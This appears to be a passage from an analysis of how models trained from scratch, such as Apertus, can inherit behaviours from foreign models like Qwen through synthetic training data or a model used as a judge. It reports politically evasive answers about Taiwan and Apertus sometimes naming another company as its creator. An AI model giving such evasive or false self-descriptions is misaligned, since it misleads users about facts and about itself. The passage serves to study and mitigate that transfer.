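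A model trained from scratch can still pick up what foreign models express openly. If a developer trains it on an evasive answer about Taiwan written by Qwen, it can learn the evasion regardless of its starting weights. A foreign model used as a judge can have the same effect by scoring such answers highly. Apertus learned its charter from a Qwen judge, and it sometimes names another company as its creator. Apertus doesn't share starting weights with those foreign models, so its identity errors seem more likely to come from traces that the team's checks missed than from hidden signals.

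Anyone can at least search Apertus's published preference data for political evasions, which nobody outside Alibaba can do with Qwen's own post-training data.

For a group that only wants to avoid lost refusals or Chinese political limits, training from scratch is a poor use of money. It would do better to start from a pretrained checkpoint, mix safety examples into the language training, take its synthetic data from a different model family, and compare the model's answers before and after that training. These steps would cost a tiny fraction of what a new pretraining run costs. A developer who trains from scratch would also still need to check the synthetic data and the judge.
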